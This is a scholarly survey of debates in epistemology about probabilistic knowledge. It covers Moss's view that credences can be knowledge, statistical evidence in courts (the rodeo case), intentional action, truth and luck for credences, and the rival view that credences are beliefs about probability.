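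The reply is stronger for the flies than for Alice. She need not have made any definite assumption about her nerves. Perhaps she only thought Bert was much more likely than anything else to be their cause, and raised her credence accordingly. She would then have no full belief about the cause that could explain what is wrong with her credence. A belief about her evidence doesn't help much to explain it either. Her evidence does make it likely that she finds Bert attractive, so if that was all she believed, she was right, and not by luck.

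A Bayesian could admit the defect but refuse to call it a lack of knowledge. She could say, for instance, that the defect is that Alice would abandon her credence if she learned about the adrenaline. The examples make a good case that coherent, justified credences can still be defective. To reach Moss's thesis, one must also accept that lucky credences lack the same thing that lucky full beliefs lack. The close resemblance between the cases supports this but doesn't prove it.

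### The rodeo

The most practical argument concerns what courts should do with statistics. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom have paid. The management picks one of them at random and sues for non-payment. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely than not to be correct. The probability that this person did not pay is 0.501, which is just enough. Yet it seems unjust to order somebody to pay on these grounds, because the same evidence would support a claim against everyone in the seats, including the 499 who bought tickets.

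In MacFarlane's version of the story, 60% of the crowd climbs the fence to avoid the entrance fee, and the defendant is a spectator called Elwood. A credence of 0.6 that Elwood climbed the fence is justified, and 0.6 is more than the law appears to require. But it seems wrong for the organisers to win with no evidence about Elwood in particular, so something besides a justified credence must be missing. The narrow margin isn't the problem, because a win still seems wrong with Easwaran's figure of 90%.

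Moss proposes that the missing element is knowledge. On her account of legal proof, the organisers win a civil case only if the judge or jury has a credence above 0.5 that the defendant is liable and this credence is knowledge. The American standard of "clear and convincing evidence" requires knowledge of a higher probability, and proof beyond reasonable doubt requires knowledge of a still higher one. Smartt's review explains why this is appealing. Many legal writers describe proof in terms close to a definition of knowledge, saying for example that it must be safe from error or free of luck. But the civil standard seemed to rule out defining proof as knowledge, because a juror who thinks a claim slightly more likely than not does not know that it is true. If credences can be knowledge, she may still know that it is more likely than not.

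Moss then has to explain why the credence of 0.6 about Elwood is not knowledge. MacFarlane summarises her answer, which is that the court cannot rule out the possibility that Elwood is an exception to the figure for the crowd. Some invented numbers show how this is meant to work. Suppose two-thirds of the spectators are opportunists, 90% of whom climbed the fence, and the remaining third are conscientious people who all paid. The overall share of fence-climbers is then

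0.9 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 0.6.

If the court thinks only about the crowd as a whole, 0.6 looks like the right credence to have about Elwood. But if it considers that he may be one of the conscientious spectators, it has to take seriously a possibility in which he is not 0.6 likely, or likely at all, to have climbed the fence, and it has no evidence against that possibility. Moss concludes that the court does not know that Elwood is 0.6 likely to have climbed the fence, although its credence of 0.6 is justified.

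The court's answer thus depends on how it divides the possibilities. Moss's theory of language uses such divisions too: what words like "might", "probably" and "if" mean depends on a division that the context supplies. In MacFarlane's example, Kenny is probably here if he has finished his book, and probably isn't if he hasn't. Someone who doesn't know whether he has finished can say, "It might be that Kenny is probably here." On Moss's theory this is right, because the speaker divides the possibilities by whether Kenny has finished, and in one of the two parts he is probably here.

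MacFarlane admires the approach but thinks it allows too many readings. Suppose a fair die has landed out of sight. "If it landed on a low number, it probably landed on an odd one" seems correct, since two of the three low numbers (1, 2 and 3) are odd. But if we divide the possibilities into the six faces, the theory also allows a reading on which the sentence is wrong, because 2 is low and certainly not odd. MacFarlane finds this reading hard to hear, and anyone who rejected the sentence because of the 2 would sound like a sophist. If people cannot switch to a finer division when they talk about dice, however, it is unclear why a court should switch to one when it thinks about Elwood.

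Moss's answer is partly moral. Under her "rule of consideration", people forming opinions about a person often have a duty to keep in mind that he or she may be an exception to the statistics. The rule is meant to explain why a birdwatcher can know that a bird is yellow from the fact that 90% of birds with its song are yellow, while a court cannot know from similar statistics that a spectator stole a seat. The birdwatcher has no such duty to the bird, but Moss thinks the rule does apply to racial profiling, where someone forms a view of a person from statistics about a group. Easwaran likes the explanation but thinks the most troubling question the theory leaves open is what separates the two kinds of case in general.

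Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, rejects Moss's account of legal proof and argues that the account depends crucially on this rule. In the example above, if the court has no duty to consider whether Elwood is an exception, it may keep treating him as just another member of the crowd. Nothing then prevents its credence of 0.6 from being knowledge, and the organisers should win.

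The rule itself is also open to doubt. A juror can keep in mind that Elwood may have paid and still think the probability that he didn't is exactly 0.6, because she already allowed for the honest spectators in reaching that number. It is also hard to confine the rule to the cases where Moss wants it to apply. Suppose a guard who is usually right testifies that he saw Elwood on the fence. The court relies on a generalisation about such witnesses, and this guard could be an exception too. If that possibility also prevents knowledge, hardly any evidence will be good enough for a verdict. If it doesn't, Moss needs to explain why the court must consider that Elwood may be unusually honest but not that the guard may be unusually unreliable. She could say that the court owes this duty to defendants, or to people whom others judge by their group, but the difference between Elwood and the guard would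 then be moral. A court that ignored it would be unfair, but that wouldn't settle whether the court lacked knowledge.

The rodeo case can also be explained without treating any credence as knowledge, and Ross, a philosopher who works on legal evidence, lists some of the ways. A verdict based on bare statistics may be unsafe. The statistics may fail to exclude an obvious way of being mistaken. Or they may not give the right kind of support, because an error would need no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket does. If Elwood turns out to have paid, that needs no special explanation, because 40% of the crowd paid too. But if the guard was wrong, there would be a reason a court could look into, such as a lie or bad light.

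Not everyone agrees that courts should reject purely statistical evidence. Ross (2021) describes one position on which such evidence is always acceptable if it is strong enough for the standard of proof, and another on which it is sometimes acceptable. Some philosophers who oppose bare statistics make an exception when the chance of error is tiny, as it can be for a DNA match. People may also be reluctant to apply general figures to individual cases of any kind, in which case their discomfort about Elwood may reflect their psychology more than what proof requires. If one trusts the discomfort, the rodeo case shows that a justified credence above 0.5 is not enough for liability. It supports Moss's thesis only to the extent that knowledge explains why such a credence is not enough better than safety or fairness does, and her explanation also needs a disputed moral rule.

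### Acting without being sure of success

Pavese also uses probabilistic knowledge to explain what people do on purpose. Philosophers have usually explained actions by beliefs and desires. For example, someone reaches into the fridge because she wants water and believes there is a bottle inside. Pavese thinks such beliefs explain only why people try things, and that explaining why they succeed on purpose requires knowledge.

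In one example, from the philosopher John Gibbons, Bobby has put a bomb in his uncle's house and presses a button to set it off. A security satellite intercepts the signal and sends the uncle a warning, which happens to be on a frequency that detonates the bomb. Bobby meant to kill his uncle and succeeded, but Pavese judges that he did not do it intentionally, because his success was too much of a coincidence. In another example, Cindy wrongly but justifiably believes that someone has rigged a lottery for her. She buys the ticket the shop hands her, and it wins. She did not win intentionally, either. According to Pavese, both had true beliefs about how to get what they wanted, but neither had knowledge.

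People often succeed on purpose without being sure that they will, which is the difficulty for this view. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes Mary, who does not believe that her paralysed arm has healed, although it has. She tries to clench her fist, and it closes. If she clenched it intentionally and knowledge requires full belief, she acted intentionally without knowing that trying would work. But Mary presumably had some confidence that it might work, or she would not have tried. Pavese argues that if credences can be knowledge, that confidence may have been knowledge.

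Pavese applies the same argument to two basketball players. Emma and John have the same record and the same evidence that they can score from where they are standing. John fully believes that he will score, and Emma, who is slightly less confident, does not. Both score. It would be absurd to say that only John scored on purpose. Despite their different levels of confidence, both can know a probabilistic content, namely that they are likely enough to score by shooting as they usually do.

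Pavese points out that a baseball player may fail nineteen times out of twenty and still hit the ball intentionally on the twentieth, so "likely enough" cannot mean "more likely than not". The general condition is that if someone intentionally succeeds in doing something, there is some means by which she knows she is sufficiently likely to succeed. How likely is sufficient depends on the task. An expert archer can meet this condition even if a gust of wind could easily have spoiled his shot. He knows that his way of shooting is likely to hit the target in normal conditions, which is a conditional credence.

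Someone who thinks that we know only ordinary propositions can accept much of this. Perhaps Emma knows a fact about her chances, and her credence merely reflects it. Pavese replies with the example of a dog, Fido, who can fetch a bone intentionally and knows how to. Fido presumably can't form opinions about chances or about how far his evidence supports a conclusion, but he can be confident of getting the bone. If his action requires knowledge, a credence looks like a better candidate for that knowledge than a belief about probability. The argument supports only the claim that credences can be knowledge, since Pavese deliberately leaves aside whether they have probabilistic contents. It will also do little to persuade anyone who doubts that intentional action requires knowledge. They can say that Mary and Fido have suitable credences, that these explain what they do, and that calling them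 knowledge adds nothing. Elsewhere, Pavese has considered another reply to Setiya, that Mary does not clench her fist intentionally after all.

Pavese raises two problems for the proposal. A good explanation should hold in similar situations, so the credence that explains an action has to be safe. This requirement is clear enough for a belief about chances. The archer's belief is safe if he would have had a good chance of hitting the target in all the similar situations where he would have that belief. But Moss does not take the credence to be a belief about chances, so Pavese asks what guarantees that safety still makes sense for it.

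The other problem is that the credence may not explain intentional success. Knowledge was introduced because beliefs explained only attempts, and Bobby's and Cindy's cases suggested that intentional success needed an explanation too. If a batter knows only that he has a sufficient chance of hitting the ball, this may explain why a hit was as likely as it was, but not why he hit it. Pavese leaves open whether that is a serious loss. It seems serious in the case of the batter who hits one ball in twenty, because he knew the same thing about his chances the nineteen times he missed.

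## How can a credence be true, and when is it right only by luck?

Ana tosses a fair coin, covers it with her hand and has a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads. If Moss is right, this credence can be knowledge. The main objection to the theory is that knowledge is factive, so Ana's credence would have to be true, and it is hard to see what could make it true. The coin shows either heads or tails, and nothing about it seems to correspond to 0.5.

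Moss replies that the ordinary rule that "S knows that p" entails p also holds when p is a constraint on credences. If Ana knows that it is 0.5 likely that the coin landed heads, then it is 0.5 likely that the coin landed heads. Calling her belief true adds nothing to this. Philosophers call this account of truth deflationary because it treats "it is true that p" as another way of saying p and doesn't require a further fact that makes p true.

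On Moss's theory, accepting that the coin is 0.5 likely to have landed heads means having a credence of 0.5 in heads. As MacFarlane points out, anyone who thinks Ana knows this must therefore share her credence. This is less strange than it sounds, because nobody can think that Ana knows the bridge is closed without believing that it is closed.

The rule also explains why two people cannot both know conflicting things about what is probable. Suppose Ana's credence in rain is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4. To say that they both know how likely rain is, Carla would need credences of 0.7 and 0.4 at once. But the rule doesn't help Carla decide which of them knows. She has to judge by her own credence, and if that is 0.55, she must say that neither knows exactly how likely rain is.

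Others deny that credences are true or false. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished critical note on Moss's book, argues that they are only more or less accurate. In an example that Moss adapts from the philosopher Andy Egan, a criminal in Paris, misled by false clues, says it is unlikely that James Bond is in London. A spy listening in from London says, "No it's not", and adds that Bond is almost certainly there. Her reply sounds fine. But if the criminal had said that it was 0.1 likely, the note argues, "No it's not" would sound wrong, because a forecast of 0.1 allows for Bond being in London. The spy could only disagree with the forecast or, if she were sure where Bond was, call it inaccurate. One common measure of inaccuracy penalizes the 0.1 forecast by −log₂(0.1), about 3.3, if Bond is in London, and by −log₂(0.9), about 0.15, if he isn't.

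If the note is right, Ana's credence of 0.5 cannot be true and so cannot be knowledge. But the note's evidence is how a few replies sound, and other replies sound better. For example, someone who hears that rain is 10% likely can naturally answer, "No, it's more like 90%."

### The coin argument

Even if credences can be true or false, there is a short argument that Ana's is false:

1. The coin landed heads or it landed tails.
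2. If it landed tails, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads, because there is no chance that it did.
3. If it landed heads, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads, because it is certain that it did.
4. So it is not 0.5 likely that the coin landed heads.

Since knowledge is factive, Ana doesn't know that heads is 0.5 likely. The same reasoning applies to any number between 0 and 1, so if it is sound, only certainties can be knowledge.

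By the rules of probability, something seems to have gone wrong. Ana's credence in heads given heads is 1, her credence in heads given tails is 0, and her unconditional credence in heads is still 0.5. Steps 2 and 3 are about the two conditional credences, and step 4 is about the unconditional one.

Moss traces the mistake to the word "or". In her theory, someone who believes outright that the coin landed heads is certain that it did, so step 1 can mean two things:

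- It is certain that the coin landed heads or tails: P(heads or tails) = 1.
- Either it is certain that it landed heads or it is certain that it landed tails: P(heads) = 1 or P(tails) = 1.

Ana's credences satisfy the first condition but not the second. Step 4 follows only from the second, which she has no reason to accept. MacFarlane thinks this is the right approach, though he has other objections to the theory.

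*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* tries to restore the argument as a proof by cases. Suppose the coin landed heads. Then it isn't 0.5 likely that it landed heads. Suppose instead that it landed tails. Again, it isn't 0.5 likely that it landed heads. One of the two cases must obtain, so the conclusion holds either way. No premise in this version contains an "or" that could be faulted. Moss could say that the two cases are really "it certainly landed heads" and "it certainly landed tails", which leave out Ana's actual state of mind. The paper replies that the inference within each case would then be a truism, when it had looked like a substantial claim.

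Moss has a better answer, which is that proof by cases is safe for claims about the coin itself, such as that it is lying flat, but not for claims about what is likely. Supposing that the coin landed heads adds information, and information affects what is likely, so what is likely under the supposition may not be likely once we drop it. But what we suppose about the coin makes no difference to whether claims about the coin itself are true.

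### What Ana will think when she looks

This answer doesn't resolve MacFarlane's own worry. Ana expects that when she lifts her hand, she will learn either that the coin certainly landed heads or that it certainly landed tails. Either way, she will know that heads is not 0.5 likely. But factivity applies to that knowledge too, so if she will know that heads is not 0.5 likely, then it is not 0.5 likely, and she doesn't know now that it is. So if she takes herself to know now that heads is 0.5 likely, she must deny that she will gain knowledge by looking. She can't deny that she will change her mind, so she must expect looking at the coin in good light to give her a false belief.

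Moss denies that Ana's two beliefs are about evidence, so Moss can't reconcile them by saying that heads is 0.5 likely on Ana's present evidence and will be certain or impossible on her later evidence.

The same problem arises when one person looks back at what another claimed to know. Suppose Lucy has one of 1,000 tickets in a lottery with a single winner. After the draw, but before she hears the result, she says she knows she probably lost. She actually won. A friend who has seen the winning number can't agree that Lucy knew she had probably lost, because the friend would then have to think that Lucy probably lost. Yet Lucy did everything right, and hundreds of other ticket holders reasoned as she did.

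The friend also knows that Luke's ticket lost. She can say he knew that he probably lost, because a probability of 1 counts as probable. But she can't say he knew that he was 0.999 likely to have lost, because her own credence that he lost is now 1. Once the result is out, she has to conclude that no ticket holder knew the exact probability of having lost. This is surprising, because that probability, 0.999, seemed to be the one thing they all knew.

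Moss can say that Lucy's credence was justified but false. She denies that the criminal in Paris believes something true for the criminal and false for the spy. She writes that the criminal's belief is not "true for her, or indeed true in any sense", but it may still be justified. Similarly, Ana could expect her later belief to be justified but not true by her present standards.

MacFarlane doubts that Ana can say even this. He suggests that calling a belief justified means saying that the believer formed it in a way likely to lead to the truth. By Ana's present standards, looking at the coin will lead her away from the truth. Even when people with different information arrive at credences that she counts as true, she will have to treat their success as luck. Moss could answer that a justified credence only has to fit a person's evidence, whether or not it is likely to be true. But this is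 hard to reconcile with her claim that reliability matters for forming credences just as it does for forming full beliefs.

MacFarlane's solution is to make the truth of a belief depend on the information of whoever assesses it. Ana's later belief is false relative to her present information but true relative to the information she will have then. She can therefore see that her later self will be following the correct rule, which is to believe what is true relative to one's information at the time. MacFarlane admits that similar worries arise for his own view, but thinks relative truth lets us describe what Ana will be doing as correct. A drawback is that whether someone knows something may also depend on who is judging. Before the result is out, another ticket holder can say that Lucy knows she probably lost while her friend says she doesn't, and neither is mistaken relative to their own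 information.

### Truth as agreement with chance

In *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, Schimmelpfennig (2023) also accepts relative truth, but ties it to chances. Her main reason for wanting more than Moss's deflationary account is another sceptical argument. If Lucy knows that she probably lost, she should be able to know that she didn't certainly win, because probably losing is incompatible with certainly winning. But until she hears the result, nothing she has learned seems to rule out that she won. So she doesn't even know that she probably lost.

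Moss answers that people have to rule out only the alternatives that are relevant in the context. Winning isn't usually relevant when Lucy is thinking about what is probable, though a sceptic can make it relevant by mentioning it. Schimmelpfennig objects that people who play lotteries often think about winning. Moss also suggests that the possibility of winning hardly threatens Lucy's belief, because anyone who thinks she probably lost already allows that she might have won. Schimmelpfennig thinks this makes the problem worse, because Lucy can't properly ignore an alternative she already has in mind. And if she could ignore it while believing that she probably lost, it's hard to see why she couldn't also ignore it while believing simply that she lost. She would then know that she lost, which hardly anyone thinks she does.

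Schimmelpfennig instead gives probabilistic contents a standard of truth. An ordinary proposition is true if its set of worlds contains the actual one. Similarly, a probabilistic content is true if its set of probability spaces contains the reference point, the space that gives the correct probabilities. If the correct probability that Lucy lost is 0.999, it is true that she probably lost and false that she certainly won. Lucy can see both just by knowing how the lottery works, so she can rule out the sceptic's alternative. It is also false that she certainly lost, which fits the common judgement that she doesn't know she lost.

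The correct probabilities could be the ones that the assessor's evidence supports. Schimmelpfennig thinks that this would answer the sceptic but not explain what is wrong with credences that are right by luck. In her example, a woman receives a letter from her town council saying that every resident has been entered in a lottery. For each resident, it says, a machine drew one ball from an urn containing 999 losing balls and one winning ball. She concludes that she has probably lost. The letter is false. The officials used 999 winning balls and one losing ball, but some secretaries secretly reversed the numbers for a few draws, including hers. So she is right that she probably lost, but she does not seem to know it.

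The natural explanation, that the letter could easily have misled her, fails if the correct probabilities are the ones her own evidence supports. In an easy draw she would have had the same letter and the same credence, and that credence would still have fitted her evidence. One could instead judge her by the evidence of somebody who knows about the urn, but by that standard Lucy's evidence misled her too, because Lucy's friend knows that Lucy won. Schimmelpfennig finds this implausible, since everything Lucy had heard about her lottery was accurate.

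The chance of losing distinguishes the two cases. Just before Lucy's draw, that chance was 0.999, which matched her information. If the other woman had been in an easy draw, the letter would have led her to a credence of 0.999 that she had lost, even though her chance of losing had been only 0.001.

The difficulty is that after the draw, the chance that Lucy lost is 0 or 1. Schimmelpfennig addresses this with David Lewis's principle that a person's credence should match the chance unless she has better information. For Lewis, evidence is admissible at a time if it affects a person's credence in an outcome only by telling her about the chance of that outcome at that time. Just before the draw, the number of tickets is admissible, but a report of the winning number is not. Schimmelpfennig proposes that for each assessor, the correct probability is the chance at the earliest time at which all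 her evidence is admissible. For Lucy, that time is just before the draw, when the chance of losing was 0.999. For the friend who has seen the result, it is after the draw, when the chance that Lucy lost is 0. The friend can therefore say that Lucy's belief is false without saying that her evidence misled her.

On this account, truth depends less on the assessor than it would if evidence set the correct probabilities, because people with different evidence can share a reference point. The false clues in Paris don't change the chance that Bond is in London, so Schimmelpfennig can agree with Moss that the criminal's belief isn't true in any sense.

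The account works best for lotteries and coins. Someone who has never looked up the billionth digit of π might sensibly have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7. But the chance that it is a 7 has always been 0 or 1, so on this account nobody could know that it is 0.1 likely to be a 7. Schimmelpfennig accepts such cases. She finds it puzzling for anyone to claim to know a precise probability when no chance corresponds to it, and points out that people could still know something less precise. If the chance that Jones smokes is 1, for example, one can know that she is at least 0.6 likely to smoke. How much knowledge of precise probabilities the account rules out depends on how many everyday events have chances between 0 and 1. Schimmelpfennig thinks that many do, but leaves a full account of chance for later work. Moss originally claimed that people often know precise probabilities. Anyone who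 doubts that events outside gambling and physics have chances between 0 and 1 would have to give up most of that claim.

### Could the credence easily have been false?

On any of these accounts, a credence can be true and still be right only by luck. In *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, Konek describes a woman, Mary, who comes home with her daughter, sees a man slumped in a chair by the fire and whispers that Daddy is probably sleeping. The man is her husband's brother, whom she thought was abroad. But her husband is asleep in the same room, in a chair she can't see. Mary's high credence that her husband is asleep in the room is reasonable and accurate, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

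When a full belief is true only by luck, a common explanation is that it is not safe. To check whether a belief is safe, we consider nearby possible worlds (ways things could easily have gone) and ask whether the person holds the belief there and whether it is false. According to *Mighty Knowledge*, Moss's key idea is that the safety condition doesn't require the belief's content to be an ordinary proposition. But probabilistic contents are not sets of worlds, so it isn't obvious what it means for one to be false at a world.

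According to Moss, the content that it is 0.6 likely that Jones smokes is true at a world if that world is 0.6 likely to be one where Jones smokes. Whether a credence is true at a nearby world is therefore a question about what is likely. The student with the jar of fruit flies could easily have bought a jar from a dishonest supplier, labelled "30% white-eyed" but containing only 5% white-eyed flies. That world is 0.05 likely to be one where the fly she takes out has white eyes. Her credence of 0.3 would be false there, so her actual credence is not safe.

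But Ana's credence about the coin seems to fail the same test. However the coin landed, there is a nearby world where it landed tails and she still has a credence of 0.5 in heads. That world can't be 0.5 likely to be one where the coin landed heads, because it is by definition a world where it landed tails. Ana's credence is false there, so it isn't safe. If this objection succeeds, even the clearest examples of probabilistic knowledge fail the safety condition.

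Moss replies that how likely something is to be true of a thing can depend on how we describe the thing. Suppose a television presenter nicknames the winning lottery ticket "Winner", and it is in fact ticket 23433. For somebody who hasn't heard the result, it is very unlikely that ticket 23433 won, but not at all unlikely that Winner won. Philosophers call claims like this hyperintensional, which means that whether they are true can change when we swap one description of a thing for another description of the same thing. Moss argues that the same goes for worlds. If we describe the nearby world as the one most like the actual world except that the coin landed tails, it isn't 0.5 likely to be a world where the coin landed heads. But if we describe the same world as the one where Ana tossed the coin slightly harder, it is 0.5 likely. Ana's credence is safe if we think of the nearby worlds in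 the second way.

MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much to the sceptic, since it implies that drawing attention to a certain description can prevent someone from having knowledge. He imagines Crito remarking that his lottery ticket probably lost. Euthydemus objects that Crito doesn't know this, because the ticket could easily have won, and then it wouldn't have been true that it probably lost. Crito is baffled. He bought the ticket because he had vividly imagined winning, and he still knows that it probably lost. Crito is surely right, and no way of describing the winning ticket seems to weaken his position.

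MacFarlane would rather say that safety doesn't apply to these contents and look for another way to exclude luck. On his theory, a probabilistic content is true or false relative to a world and a body of information. If the information stays the same, a credence of 0.5 that is true at one world is true at all of them. So a true belief with purely probabilistic content is always safe, like a true mathematical belief. He doesn't see this as a problem, since safety was never supposed to be sufficient for knowledge. But it leaves the luck of the student with the flies unexplained. If her credence of 0.3 is true, it is automatically safe, even though she could easily have bought a mislabelled jar.

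### Skill at getting things right

Konek states two conditions that a credence must meet to be knowledge, and both concern its accuracy instead of its truth. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, and the closer it is to 0 if the proposition is false. The anti-luck condition is that the credence could not easily have been wildly inaccurate. The ability condition is that its accuracy must come from the person's cognitive ability.

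People who meet one of these conditions usually meet the other, but Konek uses two election forecasters to show that someone can meet either one alone. The first studies the polls skilfully and becomes confident, correctly, that candidate A will win. Without her knowledge, thugs were about to drug many of A's supporters on the morning of the vote, and failed only because they slipped on the ice and broke their vials. Her credence is accurate because of her skill, but it could easily have been very inaccurate. The second forecaster doesn't know how to read a poll, but a rich admirer secretly follows her predictions and pays voters to make them come true. She could not easily have been wrong, but not because of any skill.

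Konek focuses on ability, since people can improve how they reason but can't control their luck. In Konek's view, people show cognitive skill when they reason so that their evidence, and not some other factor, explains as much as possible of how accurate or inaccurate their credences are. This is different from having a strong tendency to be accurate. Suppose a patient has locked herself in her flat and her doctor can only ask questions through the door. If he reasons well, he will spread his credence over several illnesses, most of which she doesn't have, so he will not be very accurate even though he has done what a skilled doctor would do.

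Two other doctors, Jim and Betsy, see a man with chest pain. Their information doesn't favour any particular cause, but Jim has a hunch that the man is hyperventilating. Betsy spreads her credence more evenly. Both then see the same test results and become confident that the man is hyperventilating, which he is. Jim is slightly more confident and so slightly more accurate, but his accuracy depends a good deal on the hunch, while Betsy's comes from the tests.

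Konek makes this precise by claiming that a past fact helps explain a later event only if it also helps explain how likely the event was at the times in between. Konek's example is a Mars rover that begins its descent with a heat shield covering its sensors. If the rover has a good guidance program, its chance of landing near the target is about the same whether it is directly above the site or half a mile to the north when it drops the shield. Its position at that moment therefore doesn't explain why it lands where it does.

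We can apply this to the doctors with some invented numbers. Suppose the man is either hyperventilating or having a heart attack, and a test indicates the correct cause 80% of the time. The penalty for inaccuracy is the squared difference between a doctor's final credence in hyperventilation and its truth value, which is 1 if the man is hyperventilating and 0 if he isn't.

| | Betsy | Jim |
|---|---|---|
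| Credence in hyperventilation before the test | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Credence if the test indicates hyperventilation | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Credence if the test indicates a heart attack | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Average penalty if he is hyperventilating | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| Average penalty if he is having a heart attack | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Betsy can expect to be equally accurate whatever is wrong with the man. Jim will be extremely accurate if his hunch is right and very inaccurate if it isn't, so whether the hunch is right explains much of how accurate he is.

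Konek turns this into advice about what credences to have before an inquiry begins. Under the well-known maximum entropy principle, people should spread their credences as evenly as their evidence allows, which in this example means 0.5 for each cause. Under Konek's alternative, the maximum sensitivity principle, they should choose starting credences that make their later accuracy depend as much as possible on ability. The two principles can recommend different credences. Suppose the test identifies 90% of heart attacks but only 60% of cases of hyperventilation. A doctor who starts at 0.5 will have an average penalty of about 0.16 if the man is having a heart attack and 0.20 if he is hyperventilating. If she starts with a credence of 0.54 in hyperventilation, the cause that the test is more likely to miss, her average penalty is about 0.18 in both cases. Konek describes this as giving the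 hypotheses an equal chance of being discovered rather than equal credence.

On Konek's account, how confident a doctor should be before a test depends on which test the hospital has, which may seem odd. One could grant that 0.54 is a good starting point for the inquiry but deny that it is how confident she should be that the man is hyperventilating. Still, the account explains well why Jim's credence is worse than Betsy's despite being more accurate. It also explains what is wrong with Mary's credence about her husband, since the sight of her brother-in-law by the fire does not explain why that credence is accurate.

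The ability condition is less helpful with the fruit flies. The student read an accurate label and drew the right conclusion from it, so her evidence explains her success as fully as it would if every supplier in her catalogue were honest. Like the forecaster and the thugs, she was both skilful and lucky, and the ability condition alone doesn't explain what she lacks. The other condition would have to explain it, but Konek's version has trouble with lotteries. Luke had a credence of 0.999 that his ticket lost, and it did. If a different ball had dropped, he would have won and his credence would have been wildly inaccurate. If that could easily have happened, he didn't even know that he had probably lost. But a credence of 0.5 can never be wildly inaccurate, even if it came from a horoscope.

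## Is knowing that something is likely just knowing a fact about probabilities?

Many of the difficulties about truth and luck arise because Moss denies that a credence is a belief about some fact. On a more conservative view, it is. Having a credence of 0.7 in rain means fully believing that rain is 0.7 probable. If Ana has this belief, it is true if rain is 0.7 probable, and she knows it if she also has good grounds and is not right merely by luck. Like Moss, defenders of this view put the number in what Ana believes, not in how strongly she believes it. But they think she believes a factual claim about a probability, which can be true or false like a claim about a distance.

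### Which probability, and on whose evidence?

Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, set out the view in general terms. To have a credence in a proposition, they propose, is to believe a claim made by adding a word such as "probably", "might" or "0.3 likely" to it. Someone who thinks only that it might rain has some credence in rain above 0, but no particular one. (Only Moon accepts the paper's conclusion, and Jackson has since published an argument against it.)

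David Christensen asked what kind of probability credences could be about, on the account that they are beliefs about probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that a student called Jocko cheated in Friday's test. If she believes something about her own credence, the account is circular, since it explains credences by beliefs about credences. It also makes her belief about herself when it should be about Jocko. If she believes something about a frequency, she must have in mind a class of cases in which four students in ten cheated, and she may never have thought of one. The account also fails if her belief is about chance. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) uses Konek's example of Amy, who has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived, though she knows that the chance is already 0 or 1.

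That leaves evidential probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that everyone already has this notion. Somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. After the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is 0 or 1, and people's credences in it could be anything. But for someone who knows only the setup, heads on the second toss is 0.5 probable in an ordinary sense.

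Moon and Jackson hold that the relevant evidence is the believer's own, so Ana's credence of 0.7 in rain is a belief that rain is 0.7 probable on her evidence. This answers the coin argument, because heads is 0.5 probable on what Ana knows, whichever way the coin under her hand landed. She also need not expect to be misled when she looks, because her belief will then be about different evidence.

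But Moss objects that this way of removing the paradox also removes disagreement. If Ana has seen only a dark sky and says rain is likely, while Ben has also heard a later forecast and says rain is unlikely, both can be right because each is describing their own evidence.

Buchanan and Dogramaci restore the disagreement by borrowing MacFarlane's idea that truth can depend on who is assessing a belief. Let P be the initial plausibility of each proposition before any evidence comes in. For an assessor with evidence E,

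"rain is 0.7 probable" is true if and only if P(rain | E) = 0.7.

Ben should therefore count Ana's belief as false, and so should Ana once she hears the forecast. Neither has to think about evidence to have such a belief. Buchanan and Dogramaci compare two children in different time zones who both believe it is noon. The time zones determine which child is right, though neither child has heard of them.

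But this makes the view much less conservative. What Ana knows is no longer a fact settled by how the world is, and the view loses its easy answer to the coin argument, because supposing that the coin landed tails adds to the evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept, as Moss does, that reasoning by cases fails for claims about probability, and discuss an old riddle that shows why. At least one of a couple's two children is a girl. Three equally likely combinations remain, and one of them has two girls, so the probability of two girls is 1/3. But if the older child is a girl, the probability is 1/2, and the same is true if the younger is a girl. At least one of them is a girl, so reasoning by cases gives the wrong answer, 1/2.

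### Why put the number in what someone believes?

The case for these views is partly linguistic, like Moss's, but Buchanan and Dogramaci add an argument from assertion. People don't assert or tell things to a degree, so someone who says that it will probably rain is not asserting "it will rain" to a moderate degree. The probability must be part of what she said. Her listeners can believe what she said, so the probability must be part of what they believe too.

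They also point out that it is hard to tell exactly how confident one is. People can usually sense how much something hurts, so if confidence were also a state with a strength, that strength should be easier to notice. They think there is often no exact level of confidence to notice. Conan Doyle wrote that Sherlock Holmes was tall without giving his exact height, and a person can likewise think rain is likely without thinking it has any exact probability.

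Their most ambitious argument concerns the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a higher credence in rain than in "rain or snow". If the objects of these attitudes are just "it will rain" and "it will rain or snow", the two are consistent, and philosophers have had to explain what is wrong in other ways, such as by the sure loss Ana faced when she bet on tea and cooking. If credences are beliefs about probability, the problem is that the two beliefs cannot both be true. Lennertz likes this argument but points out that it assumes the everyday notion of evidential support obeys the mathematical rules, and that people can know this without investigating the world. Theorists who reject one of the rules would then be confused about what "probable" means, which seems a harsh conclusion.

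Moon and Jackson add that the view makes probabilistic knowledge unmysterious, because if credences are beliefs, they can be justified, safe or right by luck in the usual ways. But their choice of evidence makes luck harder to explain than they suggest, as Schimmelpfennig's false letter from the town council showed. The recipient would have had the same evidence even in a draw that nearly everyone won, so her belief about that evidence is safe.

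### Thinkers without the concept of probability

The philosopher Keith Frankish objects that young children and animals can be more or less confident of things without having the concept of probability. Moon and Jackson answer that the concept need not be sophisticated, since a small child can think that Sally is probably at the shopping mall and couldn't be at the North Pole. People also naturally say that a dog thinks it might get a bone.

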